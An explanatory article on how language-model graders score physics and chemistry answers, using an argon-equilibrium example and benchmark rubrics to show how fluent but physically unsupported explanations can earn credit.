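# Model grading of scientific reasoning and its credit for fluent but physically unsupported explanations

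## What does a model grader do with a scientific answer?

A model grader is a language model that scores answers from students or other language models. It reads the answers as text and returns a mark, a verdict of right or wrong, or a preference for one answer over another. Researchers usually call the grader an LLM (large language model) judge and the practice LLM-as-a-judge. In physics, chemistry and materials science, model graders now mark exam answers and score models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for comparing models.

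A model grader can mistakenly give marks to an explanation that reads well but is physically unsupported, meaning that its central claim conflicts with physical law or the evidence, or has no mechanism that would make it true. Over-crediting means giving marks to a wrong or unsupported answer, and under-crediting means refusing marks to a correct one.

### A fluent wrong answer

In one introductory chemistry question, nitrogen, hydrogen and ammonia have reached equilibrium (N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃) in a rigid vessel at constant temperature. Someone pumps in argon, which reacts with none of them. Does the equilibrium shift?

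A student might reason like this. Adding argon raises the total pressure. By Le Chatelier's principle, a system at equilibrium partly counteracts a disturbance, so this one will reduce the pressure by moving to the side with fewer gas molecules. There are four molecules on the left and two on the right, so the equilibrium shifts towards ammonia. The student's conclusion is wrong, even though the principle is real, the count is right and each step follows from the one before.

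The reaction quotient, Q, determines the answer. It compares the product with the reactants using their partial pressures. The partial pressure of a gas is the pressure it would exert if it were alone in the vessel.

$$Q = \frac{p_{\mathrm{NH_3}}^2}{p_{\mathrm{N_2}}\,p_{\mathrm{H_2}}^3}$$

At equilibrium, Q equals a constant, K, which depends only on temperature. When Q is below K, the reaction makes ammonia until the two are equal again, and when Q is above K, ammonia breaks down. Suppose a mixture is at equilibrium with nitrogen, hydrogen and ammonia at partial pressures of 1, 3 and 2 bar. Then Q and K are both 2²/(1 × 3³) = 4/27, or about 0.148. Adding 4 bar of argon raises the total pressure from 6 to 10 bar, but the partial pressures of the other three gases stay the same (assuming ideal gases, whose molecules do not affect one another). Q is therefore still 4/27, and the equilibrium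 does not shift.

The student has applied a rule that holds for compression. If a piston halves the volume, the partial pressures double to 2, 6 and 4 bar, Q drops to 1/27, and the reaction does make more ammonia. Adding argon to a rigid vessel raises the total pressure without compressing the reacting gases. The mistake is worse if the vessel can expand to keep the total pressure at 6 bar. Adding enough argon to double the volume then lowers the partial pressures to 0.5, 1.5 and 1 bar, Q rises to 16/27, four times K, and the reaction shifts towards the reactants.

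The student's answer is fluent and internally coherent, but it is not physically supported. It reads easily and handles the vocabulary of the field, and its steps follow from one another without contradiction. Other answers combine these three properties differently. "Fewer molecules on the ammonia side, so the system moves towards the reactants to lower the pressure" is just as fluent but incoherent. "Argon not react, volume same, each pressure same, Q same, no shift" is clumsy but correct. A grader can see fluency and coherence in the text, but to assess physical support it has to use some physics of its own or get it from somebody else's solution.

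### Why a language model does the marking

The simplest grader is a program that compares an answer with a key. It does well on multiple choice and badly on almost everything else. For *StudyBench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a checker for physics problems with separate rules for nine kinds of answer, from numbers to short phrases. It rejected 5,981 of the 6,720 answers that one model gave to a set of olympiad problems. When they passed the rejected answers to a model grader, it accepted 1,753, about 29 percent, as equivalent to the key. These included rearranged formulas, a *k* where the key had *k*_B for Boltzmann's constant, and intervals in place of inequalities. Any physicist would accept such differences, but Chen and colleagues report no human check of the 1,753 answers, so the model grader may have accepted some wrongly.

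One option is to ask only questions whose answers a program can parse. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a paper on olympiad mathematics, argues that this restriction narrows what a benchmark can test, and it uses a language model to read the answers instead. A long explanation gives a program little to parse anyway. A correct answer to "Why does the amount of ammonia stay the same?" can be worded in many ways, and a wrong answer can use nearly all the same words.

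Specialists can read explanations, but their work is expensive and slow. *Metric Match* (2026) puts the cost of labelling by oncologists at up to $500 an hour. In *PaperBench* (2025), a benchmark in which models try to replicate AI research papers, expert grading took tens of hours because the rubric (a list of criteria with points) typically had hundreds of entries. In *FrontierScience*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran nine models 30 times each on 60 research problems in physics, chemistry and biology. They used GPT-5 to grade the 16,200 long answers, which would take a PhD-level reader 2,700 hours at ten minutes each.

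Model grading took its present form in work on chatbots. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, called human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly" and tested whether GPT-4 could replace it. They wrote 80 two-part questions, collected replies from six models and had 58 people, mostly graduate students, choose between pairs of replies. Excluding ties, GPT-4 and a human picked the same reply 85 percent of the time, while two humans agreed 81 percent of the time. This is good evidence that GPT-4 could predict which reply people would prefer, but much weaker evidence about scientific correctness, which the raters were not there to establish.

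### Inside one grading call

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models mark physics answers at Durham University. For structured questions, they used a very simple prompt containing the question, the answer, the number of marks available and, in some runs, a model solution. When a solution is included, the instructions tell the grader to compare the answer with it, award a whole number of marks, add no criteria beyond what the solution implies, and give credit for a different method if it is clearly correct. The grader returns one line of machine-readable text containing a single integer.

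If the argon question carries two marks, the model outputs only a 0, a 1 or a 2. It generates that digit as it generates any other text, from the prompt and what it learned in training, and the call does not require it to work out Q. Yeadon and colleagues asked for only the mark because they could not hold the amount of reasoning constant across models from different companies. A pilot with one model suggested that explicit step-by-step prompting can reduce the error.

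Other designs ask the grader for different outputs. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 write a short explanation and then a rating from 1 to 10. *SciEGQA* (2025), a set of questions about scientific documents, has five models each answer only "correct" or "incorrect" and takes the majority verdict. Three design choices matter more than the output format.

A grader can score an answer by itself or compare it with another. Comparison requires many more judgments as answers are added, since ten answers make 45 pairs, and the order of the two answers can change the result. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two deliberately similar replies, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65 percent of cases. Scoring each answer by itself avoids both problems, though the scores may drift when a new model takes over the grading. A more basic problem for science is that comparison still produces a winner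 when both answers are wrong. In an elementary logic example from Zheng and colleagues, both replies called a true statement false. GPT-4 described both as accurate and preferred the one that was "slightly clearer and more concise", although it solved the problem correctly when they asked it separately.

**The final answer or the process.** Chen and colleagues tell their grader, "You are not grading the derivation." If the final answer matches the key, the student passes. That rule is sensible for checking a number, but by design it also passes answers with bad explanations. For example, a student who writes that the equilibrium does not shift because argon is inert would pass, even though the reason is wrong. Argon is equally inert in the vessel that expands, and there the equilibrium does shift. Process grading also looks at the steps, usually with a rubric. A rubric for this question might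 give a point for noticing that the partial pressures stay the same. Wang and colleagues use both methods in one benchmark. For olympiad problems, the grader compares the final expression, number or phrase with the key. For research problems, it awards up to ten rubric points, some of them for intermediate steps, and seven count as a success. Wang and colleagues concede that the rubric is less objective and depends on the grader's ability. The gap between answer and argument is well known in mathematics. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which leading models often failed to give a valid argument even when their final answer was correct.

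**With or without a reference.** A reference answer is a solution that the grader receives as correct. Reference-free grading omits it, often because none is available. Durham does not release its exam solutions, so Yeadon and colleagues had their models mark 771 exam answers without them, and for a real research question there may be no solution to supply. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a grader on ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair of replies in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 cases. The failures fell to 6 when they told it to solve the problem before grading, and to 3 when they had it solve the problem in a separate call and then gave it that solution as a reference. Twenty cases with a 2023 model aren't enough to estimate how often a current grader fails, but they suggest that the wrong answer itself was misleading the grader, because the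 solution that helped most was GPT-4's own.

### Measuring a grader

Researchers test a grader by comparing its marks with marks they trust more, usually from specialists. Suppose a specialist has sorted 100 answers to the argon question into 80 correct and 20 wrong, and a model grader then passes or fails each one.

| Specialist's verdict | Grader accepts | Grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (80) | 76 | 4 |
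| Wrong (20) | 5 | 15 |

*Exact agreement* is the share of answers that the grader judges correctly, by passing a correct one or failing a wrong one. Here it is 91 percent. A *false acceptance* is a wrong answer that the grader passes. The grader passes 5 of the 20 wrong answers, so its false acceptance rate is 25 percent and its correct rejection rate is 75 percent. A *false rejection* is a correct answer that the grader fails. The grader fails 4 of the 80 correct answers, a rate of 5 percent.

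Exact agreement flatters a grader when most answers are correct. One that accepted everything would agree with the specialist 80 percent of the time and catch no errors at all. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each grader says yes:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. For the grader in the table these are 0.91 and 0.686, so kappa is about 0.71, while the grader that accepts everything has a kappa of 0. By the convention in *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), 0.4 to 0.6 is moderate agreement and 0.6 or above is substantial. The correction for chance can be large. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 model graders on the chatbot questions of Zheng and colleagues and found that 85 percent exact agreement corresponds to a kappa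 of only about 0.48.

The meaning of an error percentage also depends on which answers it is a share of. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, a GPT-5 grader given the correct answer agreed with a deterministic, rule-based checking program on 99.31 percent of 70,431 answers. It was too lenient on 0.50 percent and too strict on 0.19 percent. These are shares of all answers, right and wrong, so the 0.50 percent is not a false acceptance rate in the sense used above. The comparison also covered only whole-number answers, which leave a grader very little to interpret. Even a correctly calculated pair of error rates reflects both how strict a grader is and how well it tells right from wrong, which signal detection theory measures separately.

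Marks on a scale need other measures. *Mean absolute error* is the average size of the gap between the two graders' marks for each answer. If a specialist gives three answers 5, 3 and 1 and the grader gives them 4, 3 and 3, the error is one mark. *Spearman correlation* compares only the order of the answers. It is 1 when both graders rank them identically and −1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other. Yeadon and colleagues imagine five essays with marks of 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20, and a marker who returns the same five marks in reverse order. The marker's average and spread match the original marks exactly, but the Spearman correlation is −1.

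The opposite case is more relevant to over-credit, because rank-order agreement can be perfect while every answer gets too high a mark. A grader that gave each of those essays two extra marks would have a Spearman correlation of 1. Something similar happened in *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), where several graders marked nine models' answers to trivia questions. One grader was a crude program that passed any reply containing the reference answer. It ranked the models almost exactly as humans did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.99, but its agreement with them on individual answers was only 0.64 on Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa. Such a grader is adequate for a benchmark that only has to rank models, but it would give a misleading mark to a student who explained the argon question wrongly.

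Agreement also depends on how many labels the grader can choose from. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had one model grade short science answers under different sets of labels, using a reference answer and grading guidelines. With two labels, correct and incorrect, the model matched the human label 76 percent of the time (kappa 0.51). With five labels, which separate partly correct answers from irrelevant or contradictory ones, it matched 57 percent of the time (kappa 0.34).

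## How does a rubric turn an explanation into points?

A rubric divides the assessment of an explanation into narrower questions, each worth some points. The grader answers each question and adds up the points. This makes marking easier to repeat and check than a single overall judgment, but the total can separate a sound explanation from an unsupported one only if the questions distinguish between them.

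### Ten points for a research question

On the research questions in FrontierScience, the OpenAI science benchmark described by Wang and colleagues, an answer passes if it earns at least 7 of the 10 rubric points. Doctoral candidates, postdoctoral researchers and professors wrote the questions and rubrics, aiming for problems that would take a specialist at least three to five hours. At least two other experts reviewed every question.

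One of the chemistry questions is about how changing the meso-nitrogens in a nickel phthalocyanine alters its electronic structure, spectra and reactivity. Phthalocyanines are large ring-shaped molecules that absorb visible light strongly, and meso-nitrogens are the nitrogen atoms that bridge the units of the ring. Much of the answer depends on the number of π electrons that move around the whole ring. A normal phthalocyanine has 18, which makes it aromatic and stable. A ring with 16 is antiaromatic and reactive, and one with 17 has an unpaired electron.

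One rubric item covers NMR (nuclear magnetic resonance) spectroscopy, which records how atomic nuclei in the molecule respond to a magnetic field. The item has three levels of credit.

| Points | What the answer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Explains that the shifted signals of the 16-electron ring come from an antiaromatic ring current, contrasts them with the broad signals of the 17-electron ring, and connects both to the electronic structure |
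| 0.5 | Identifies the basic patterns without clearly connecting them to ring currents or electronic structure |
| 0 | Misinterprets the data, or fails to connect the spectra to electronic properties |

To get full credit, an answer must explain that a magnetic field makes the electrons of an antiaromatic ring set up a current opposite to that of an aromatic one, and that this current moves the signals. For half credit, it only has to report the pattern in the signals. The line between half and zero is blurred, because an answer that reports the pattern without connecting it to anything fits the descriptions of both. The items on light absorption, electrochemistry and reactivity have the same three levels. If all ten points worked this way, an answer with four full explanations and six half-credit descriptions would score 7 and pass.

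Wang and colleagues print a sample answer beside this rubric. The answer first explains that traditional synthesis forms the ring in a single step and gives little control over the bridging nitrogens, which is close to the rubric's description of a full-point answer. It later states that electron-donating groups lower the energy of the lowest unoccupied molecular orbital (the lowest energy level that holds no electrons), when they normally raise it. The answer loses credit for an error like this only if a rubric item covers the subject of the error, and then it loses at most that item's point.

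GPT-5, the grader, receives the question, the rubric and the answer, but not the question author's full solution. Under the prompt, it must grade "strictly, but fairly", reason through each item and finish with a single total, which may be a decimal. It must also make no judgements of its own and treat the rubric as the gold standard, even where the answer seems right and the rubric wrong. This keeps GPT-5 from replacing a specialist's criteria with its own opinions, but it also prevents GPT-5 from lowering the score for errors outside the rubric, even if it detects them. GPT-5 cannot avoid judgement completely, though, because deciding whether an answer "correctly explains" an NMR signal takes some knowledge of chemistry.

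Specialists using the same rubric might not arrive at the same totals as the model. In a list of guidelines for the questions, Wang and colleagues write that model judgements "did not meaningfully differ" from human ones, but they don't report how many answers people also marked or how large the differences were. In an appendix, they tell question writers to keep the gap between human and model marks within half a point, which is a target rather than a measurement. Yeadon and colleagues measured agreement in physics and found that it depended strongly on the task. Even a gap of half a point can change a verdict, turning a pass at 7 into a fail at 6.5.

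At the benchmark's launch, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced, each passed on 25 percent of their attempts at the research questions. The scores were low partly because the writers deliberately discarded or reworked questions on which OpenAI's internal models did well. We can't tell from the pass rate alone how much a slightly stricter or more lenient grader would have changed it, because that depends on how many answers scored close to 7.

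### A wrong answer with eight points

A made-up rubric shows how an answer can collect points without a correct mechanism. It has five items worth 2 points each and a pass mark of 7, as in FrontierScience. There are two answers to grade, both to the question about adding argon to a rigid vessel. One is fluent but wrong, explaining that the higher total pressure pushes the equilibrium towards ammonia. The other is correct but clumsily written: "Argon not react, volume same, each pressure same, Q same, no shift."

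| Item (2 points each) | Wrong answer, lenient grader | Wrong answer, stricter grader | Correct answer, either grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names Le Chatelier's principle | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Counts the moles of gas on each side | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Notes the rise in total pressure | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Links pressure to equilibrium | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Concludes that nothing shifts | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 8 (pass) | 6 (fail) | 4 (fail) |

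The graders disagree only about whether the wrong answer links pressure to equilibrium. It does, but incorrectly. The rubric doesn't specify whether an incorrect link counts, so one grader passes the answer and the other fails it.

Better wording would settle the disagreement. If the item required the answer to explain that the equilibrium depends on the partial pressures of the reacting gases, every grader would give the wrong answer 6 points. That would still be 2 more than the correct answer gets, because three of the items give points just for mentioning a topic. A student who has memorised the chapter on Le Chatelier's principle will name the principle, count the molecules and mention the total pressure, whether or not they understand why argon makes no difference.

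The wrong answer also loses few points for its false central claim, because no item deducts points for a false statement. It misses the 2 points for the conclusion, the same number the correct answer misses by not naming Le Chatelier. Since the points are added together, points for side issues can outweigh those for answering the question correctly.

The FrontierScience rubrics are more careful, because their writers had to set specific conditions for credit, such as writing a particular equation. In a question on plasma physics, most of the points are for particular formulas, and the correct condition for a wave to become unstable earns 1.5 points. A fluent derivation that went wrong early would earn few of these points. But one point is for limiting the analysis to the first two harmonics, which the question already states is enough.

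Two of the other guidelines make the faults of the argon rubric harder to avoid. Items must be affirmative, stating what earns credit, which leaves no natural place to list claims that an answer must not make. Items must also be independent, so an answer that gets the central point wrong keeps its marks for everything else. Both rules probably help graders mark consistently. Some rubrics avoid the problem by adding criteria that can block a pass regardless of the total score.

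Dropping half credit does not help with this either. In *What a difference two years make* (2026), GPT-6 Astra marked a handwritten physics exam using all-or-nothing criteria, so an answer could earn partial credit only by meeting some criteria and missing others. The criteria came with rules for crediting work that follows consistently from an earlier error. Teachers often mark this way so that a student does not lose all the points on a question for one arithmetic slip. But the argon student's error is a wrong principle, the assumption that total pressure decides the equilibrium. The rest of the answer follows consistently from it, so a grader who treated the assumption as a slip would give the rest full credit.

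### Marks for form

Other rubrics give points for the way an explanation is built. *When Does Critique Improve AI-Assisted Theoretical Physics?* (Niarchos, Papageorgakis and colleagues, 2026) tests a system called SCALAR on three textbook problems in quantum field theory and string theory. One model attempts the problem, another criticises the attempt, and a grader with a reference solution marks it out of 100. Correctness is worth 50 points, and rigour, logical flow, justification, completeness and physical consistency are worth 10 each.

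The grader measures justification by the average number of explanation steps per result. An average of three or more earns all 10 points, and an average below one earns at most 3. The steps don't have to be true. The argon student gives three before the conclusion (the pressure rises, the system counteracts it, there are fewer molecules on the ammonia side) and would get full marks for justification.

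Length can even affect the mark for correctness, which depends on the number of errors divided by the number of steps. One error in four steps is a density of 0.25, which puts the answer between 27 and 41 points out of 50. Adding eight true but unnecessary steps lowers the density to about 0.08, which is in the range for 42 to 49 points. But that range is also meant for answers with "only minor computational errors", so a careful grader might refuse to use it here, even though the formula allows it.

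SCALAR fails any attempt whose final answer does not match the reference, whatever its total score. A pass also requires at least 80 points overall and at least 40 for correctness. The argon student could not pass, but an attempt with the right final answer and a weak argument could. The rubric describes answers with 27 to 41 points for correctness as having "substantial gaps", yet an answer with 40 can reach 80 by earning 40 of the 50 points for the other criteria.

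The safeguard does not apply to the average scores, which matter for the study's conclusions. When Claude Haiku 4.5 solved two of the problems with a stronger Claude model as critic, the style of criticism clearly affected the mean score (p = 0.0009) but had no significant effect on the pass rate (p = 0.27). The mean score is not enough to tell whether the solutions improved in ways that a pass rate is too coarse to show, or improved mainly in form.

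Even with such detailed criteria, the graders disagreed. Niarchos and colleagues had two models grade the same 300 runs on a string theory exercise, using the same rubric and reference solution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed about 1 percent of the runs and QwQ-32B passed 31 percent. The researchers checked outliers and ambiguous verdicts by hand and found QwQ's scores broadly consistent with their own review, so leniency does not necessarily explain the gap. But the rubric and reference solution clearly left a lot to the grader's judgment.

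SCALAR at least records its six criteria separately. *Scientific Logicality Enriched Methodology for LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked a physicist and ChatGPT-5 to give each of 200 physics solutions a single mark from 1 to 10 for "logicality", which covers correct physics, a coherent chain of steps and progress towards the answer. Both raters had the reference answer and a list of the key steps, so they could catch a wrong conclusion. But someone who later sees only a 5 can't tell whether the solution made true statements in a muddled order or argued tidily from a false premise.

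Yu and colleagues used these ratings to check automatic measures of logicality, which compare a solution's sentences with the key steps. The measures tracked both sets of ratings well, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.83 for the measure closest to factual accuracy. They were much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Averaged over the three measures, solutions with correct answers scored 43.9 out of 100 and those with incorrect answers 39.7. The difference is statistically significant, but it is so small that the score is a weak guide to whether any one solution is right. Yu and colleagues also found that their model grader varied a lot on proofs and derivations of formulas, and they measured accuracy only on multiple-choice and numerical questions.

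A third approach gives marks for supporting evidence but allows some plausible claims without it. In *Simulate, Reason, Decide*, Yang, Li and Rodríguez (2026) had language models grade explanations of simulations of epidemics and supply chains, so the evidence comes from outside physics and chemistry. On their five-point scale for scientific soundness, an explanation can get a 4 with one uncited claim if the claim is "plausible and consistent with domain knowledge". That is reasonable for a side remark, but the mark is still 4 if the uncited claim is the mechanism on which everything else depends. Claims that contradict established evidence get a 1, but soundness is only one of four criteria that the grader averages. An explanation with a 1 for soundness and a 5 for everything else averages 4, the same as one that gets a 4 throughout.

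Yang and colleagues told the graders to score each criterion independently. In 27 of their 36 combinations of model, method and subject, however, the average mark for scientific soundness is identical to the average mark for consistency with the simulator's mechanism. The two qualities may go together, or the graders may have formed one impression of each explanation and used it for both marks. If they did the latter, the extra criterion added very little information.

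### Many criteria in one call

A grader often sees all the criteria at once, and this may change the marks. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, asked six models whether chatbot replies broke any of 57 rules adapted from those OpenAI sets for its own models. The rules cover behaviour, such as being concise or not giving regulated advice, and the study did not test the marking of science. Each model judged 500 exchanges, both one rule at a time and with all the rules together, and repeated every judgement five times.

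Depending on the model, between 64.9 and 78.9 percent of the rules drew significantly different verdicts when the model was given one rule at a time than when it was given all 57. The model almost always found fewer violations with the full set. In one exchange, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled this a violation when given only the rule on regulated advice, but found no violation of any rule when given all 57. In another exchange, a chatbot told someone who was "a bit buzzed" to take the wheel from a drunker driver. Liao and colleagues show that GPT-OSS-120B labelled this possible encouragement of illegal behaviour when given only the relevant rule, but "encouraging safe behavior" when given the full set.

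Liao and colleagues also counted how often a model's verdict on a whole set of rules conflicted with its separate verdicts on each rule. This happened in roughly 10 to 30 percent of exchanges with two rules and 40 to 80 percent with all 57. Part of the rise is arithmetic, because one violation in a separate call is enough to create a conflict, and more rules give more chances for one. A model that never found a violation in a full set but flagged each rule alone in 2 percent of exchanges would contradict itself in about 4 percent of exchanges with two rules and 68 percent with 57, if the flags were independent. The shifts in individual rules are therefore better evidence of a real change in strictness, although the share of rules that shifted does not measure the size of the shifts. The study also has no correct verdicts for comparison, so the more lenient reading may sometimes have been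 the better one.

When the models had to give a verdict on every rule before the overall verdict, the overall verdict almost always matched the individual ones, so the problem lay in their changing judgments of individual rules rather than in adding them up. Requiring a verdict on every rule made three models more consistent with their separate verdicts and two less consistent. This is relevant to prompts like the one for FrontierScience, in which GPT-5 reasons through each item before it gives a total.

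It is unclear how this applies to a science rubric. A ten-point rubric is much shorter than a list of 57 rules, although PaperBench rubrics typically have hundreds of entries. The direction of the effect is also uncertain, because a lenient model in this study flags fewer broken rules, whereas a lenient grader on a science rubric marks more criteria as met. A long list could raise scores by making the grader more lenient, or lower them by making it check each item less closely and miss things the answer got right.

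## Can an explanation be coherent and still lack a valid physical mechanism?

The wrong answer about argon shows that an explanation can be coherent and still lack a valid physical mechanism. Measuring how often this happens in research problems requires scoring an explanation's coherence separately from its claims about the world. Sourav, He and colleagues (2026) tried to do this for materials science, mainly batteries, in *Matter to Mechanism*.

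An automated pipeline turned each of 2,645 selected papers into a problem, a published hypothesis and a chain of reasoning between them. In one example, a battery cathode loses capacity because lithium ions move through it slowly, it conducts electrons poorly and it gives off oxygen. The published remedy is to replace some of the oxygen with fluorine, grind the particles smaller and coat them with carbon, and the hypothesis explains which fault each change corrects. An AI system gets only the problem and has to propose its own hypothesis and lay out its reasoning in steps.

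Sourav and colleagues score the results from 0 to 1 on six measures, including two meant to capture how coherent the reasoning is and how specific the mechanism is.

| Source of the hypotheses | Coherence | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers | 0.763 | 0.207 |
| Gemini-Direct, a general model with a detailed prompt | 0.746 | 0.038 |
| ChemDFM-8B, a model specialised in chemistry | 0.554 | 0.171 |

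Gemini-Direct is almost as coherent as the published work but less than a fifth as specific. ChemDFM-8B is much less coherent than Gemini-Direct but more than four times as specific. The two scores vary separately, but the formulas are needed to see how they relate to physics.

### What the formulas count

A program calculates all six measures from the text, without a model grader or a specialist. For coherence, it mostly looks at how many words the steps share. The overlap between two steps is the number of different words they have in common, divided by the number of different words in both together:

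$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The coherence score is highest when neighbouring steps overlap by about 0.25, the last step shares many words with the hypothesis, the steps as a whole don't repeat one another, and each step is about 70 to 80 words long. False steps can meet these conditions as easily as true ones. Sourav and colleagues took the 0.25 target from the published set, which gives the published hypotheses a small advantage.

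To score specificity, the program searches for terms on three lists. Each of 44 electrochemical terms, such as "Jahn-Teller" and "solid electrolyte interphase", has a weight of 3, and each of 23 materials terms, such as "porosity", has a weight of 1.5. Vague words like "novel" and "promising" still add to the score, with a weight of 0.5. The program also counts quantities with units and the names of laboratory techniques, and it gives a higher score when the mechanism is long compared with the hypothesis. Each electrochemical term adds about 0.05 to the vocabulary part of the score, so any 20 of them earn full marks for that part, whatever claims they are used to make.

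The sentence "A stable solid electrolyte interphase slows capacity fade" is correct because the interphase, a thin layer that forms on the anode, keeps the electrolyte from reacting with the anode. Changing "stable" to "unstable" makes the sentence wrong, because a layer that keeps cracking exposes fresh anode, and the reaction then uses up more lithium and electrolyte. Both versions get the same specificity score because it measures specialised wording and detail, which are often present in correct chemistry but can also appear in incorrect chemistry.

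A low score doesn't mean that a hypothesis is false. Sourav and colleagues cite a proposal that "optimizing composition and microstructure" will improve ion transport and conductivity. It scores 0.74 for coherence and 0.03 for specificity, while the published hypothesis for the same problem scores 0.71 and 0.42. A chemist could hardly call the vague proposal wrong, but it is physically unsupported because it names no mechanism that would make it true. Gemini-Direct's average of 0.038 suggests that many of its hypotheses were similarly vague, but it doesn't show how many contained bad chemistry.

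The plausibility measure doesn't settle that question. Its program checks for the elements expected in a given type of battery, words such as "scalable" and "low-cost", and a claimed outcome with a number in it. It also adds points for the strength of the evidence in the source paper, which the AI system never saw. A fourth measure, alignment with the problem, gives points for phrases such as "thereby" and "leading to". The published hypotheses have the lowest alignment of any group, at 0.110, compared with 0.257 for ChemDFM-8B. Sourav and colleagues suggest that this is partly because models repeat the wording of the problem.

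They also tried to inflate their own scores with three tricks, using 75 texts for each. Alignment rose by 0.133 when the text mirrored the problem, by 0.068 when they stuffed it with jargon and by 0.060 when they added verbose fake reasoning. The weighted total of the six measures fell by 0.035 to 0.054 each time, partly because specificity and plausibility dropped.

Jargon stuffing lowered specificity by 0.131, which is odd because the measure counts jargon. The added terms may not have been on the measure's word lists, or the new texts may have lost units and technique names that had earned credit. The original texts must have averaged at least 0.131 for specificity, more than three times Gemini-Direct's average, so they were not typical of that model's output. These tricks failed in the test, but someone who had read the word lists could probably do better.

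The published total for Gemini-Retrieval, a version that also retrieves background material, is 0.388, but its six scores add up to 0.438 under the stated weights. The higher total would put it ahead of ChemDFM-8B, which Sourav and colleagues rank first among the AI systems with 0.427. The separate scores for coherence and specificity are therefore safer to use than the ranking.

### Two graders and many ties

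A model grader might at least identify an unstable interphase as bad. Sourav and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old models, compare pairs of hypotheses for the same problem. The graders judged which hypothesis dealt better with the fault, which had the deeper mechanism and which would be more useful to a researcher. They compared each pair of AI systems on 50 problems and received every pair of hypotheses in both orders.

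The two graders agreed at a rate of only 0.32, and on average 23.6 percent of verdicts flipped with the order of presentation. In 50 comparisons of ChemDFM-8B with Gemini-Direct, Pro returned 36 ties, while Flash returned 5 and strongly preferred ChemDFM-8B. The graders could therefore have agreed on at most 19 of the 50 comparisons (5 ties and 14 winners), or 38 percent. Much of their disagreement in this match-up came from Pro's ties rather than from the graders choosing opposite winners.

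The source of the ties is unclear, because the printed prompt allows only A or B as an answer. Sourav and colleagues may have recorded a tie when a verdict changed with the order, but they don't say so. They also had no specialists judge the same pairs, so we can't tell whether Flash preferred ChemDFM-8B for its chemistry or for its chemical vocabulary.

### The right product by the wrong route

Organic chemistry allows a stricter test, because a reaction mechanism is a definite sequence of steps in which bonds break and form. Hydroxide reacts with the ester ethyl propanoate to give propanoate and ethanol. A student could explain this by saying that hydroxide attacks the carbon of the C=O group and pushes out the ethoxy group, which becomes ethanol. The student could also say that hydroxide attacks and bonds to the ethyl group, forming ethanol and leaving propanoate behind. Both explanations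 are coherent and give the right products.

Chemists can tell the two mechanisms apart by labelling the oxygen between the C=O group and the ethyl group with a heavy isotope. The labelled oxygen ends up in the ethanol in the first mechanism and stays in the propanoate in the second. Chemists find it in the ethanol, so the second explanation conflicts with the evidence, even though a grader who checked only the products would pass it.

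Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *oMeBench*, score the steps themselves. A model gets the reactants, the conditions and the product, and has to supply each step's type and the intermediate, the molecule that the step leaves behind. Because the product is in the prompt, ending with the right one proves very little. A program then lines up the model's steps with a reference mechanism for the reaction. There are 196 reference reactions, which experts checked and largely corrected by hand. The strict score is

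$$S = \sum_k w_k m_k$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of reference step $k$ and $m_k$ is 1 if the model has both the type and the structure right, and 0 otherwise. The weights add up to 1. A second score gives partial credit for an intermediate that is similar to the reference, but only if the type of step is correct.

The weights keep easy steps from making up for a missing central one. One reaction in the set, the Nazarov cyclisation, closes a ring of five carbon atoms in four steps. The ring closure has a weight of 0.57, so a model that gets only the other three steps right scores 0.43.

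Xu and colleagues also report how many of the intermediates are "valid", which means only that a chemistry program can read the structure. The check catches typing errors and some impossible molecules, such as those with five bonds to a carbon atom, but it doesn't show that the molecule would form in the reaction. In October 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 90.5 percent of its intermediates valid and a strict score of 34.9 out of 100. GPT-5 had 90.4 percent valid and a strict score of 23.6. Both models are now long out of date, but their results show that a model can write mostly readable structures and still score poorly on whether its steps are correct.

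A ChemDFM model scored 0.0 on both counts, though it has 8 billion parameters, the same as the one that did well on specificity in Matter to Mechanism. The model may only have failed to produce the required format, so the score is weak evidence about its grasp of chemistry, but it is still a reason not to treat the model's specialised vocabulary as proof of understanding.

One of Xu and colleagues' own examples shows a weakness of step-by-step scoring. A base turns a tosylhydrazone, a compound that can release nitrogen gas, into an alkene. In the reference mechanism, the nitrogen leaves behind a positively charged carbon atom, which then prompts the loss of a proton. In the model's mechanism, the base removes a second proton early on, which leads to a negatively charged carbon atom that picks up a proton at the end. The expert comments describe this route as "nonphysical" and as a case of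 the right product from a wrong mechanism.

The question specified only "Base", however, and with a strong enough base the model's route is the textbook mechanism of the Shapiro reaction. The model left a charge off one intermediate, but its overall route was sound for such bases. A program that compares steps with a single reference can't give credit for a second valid route.

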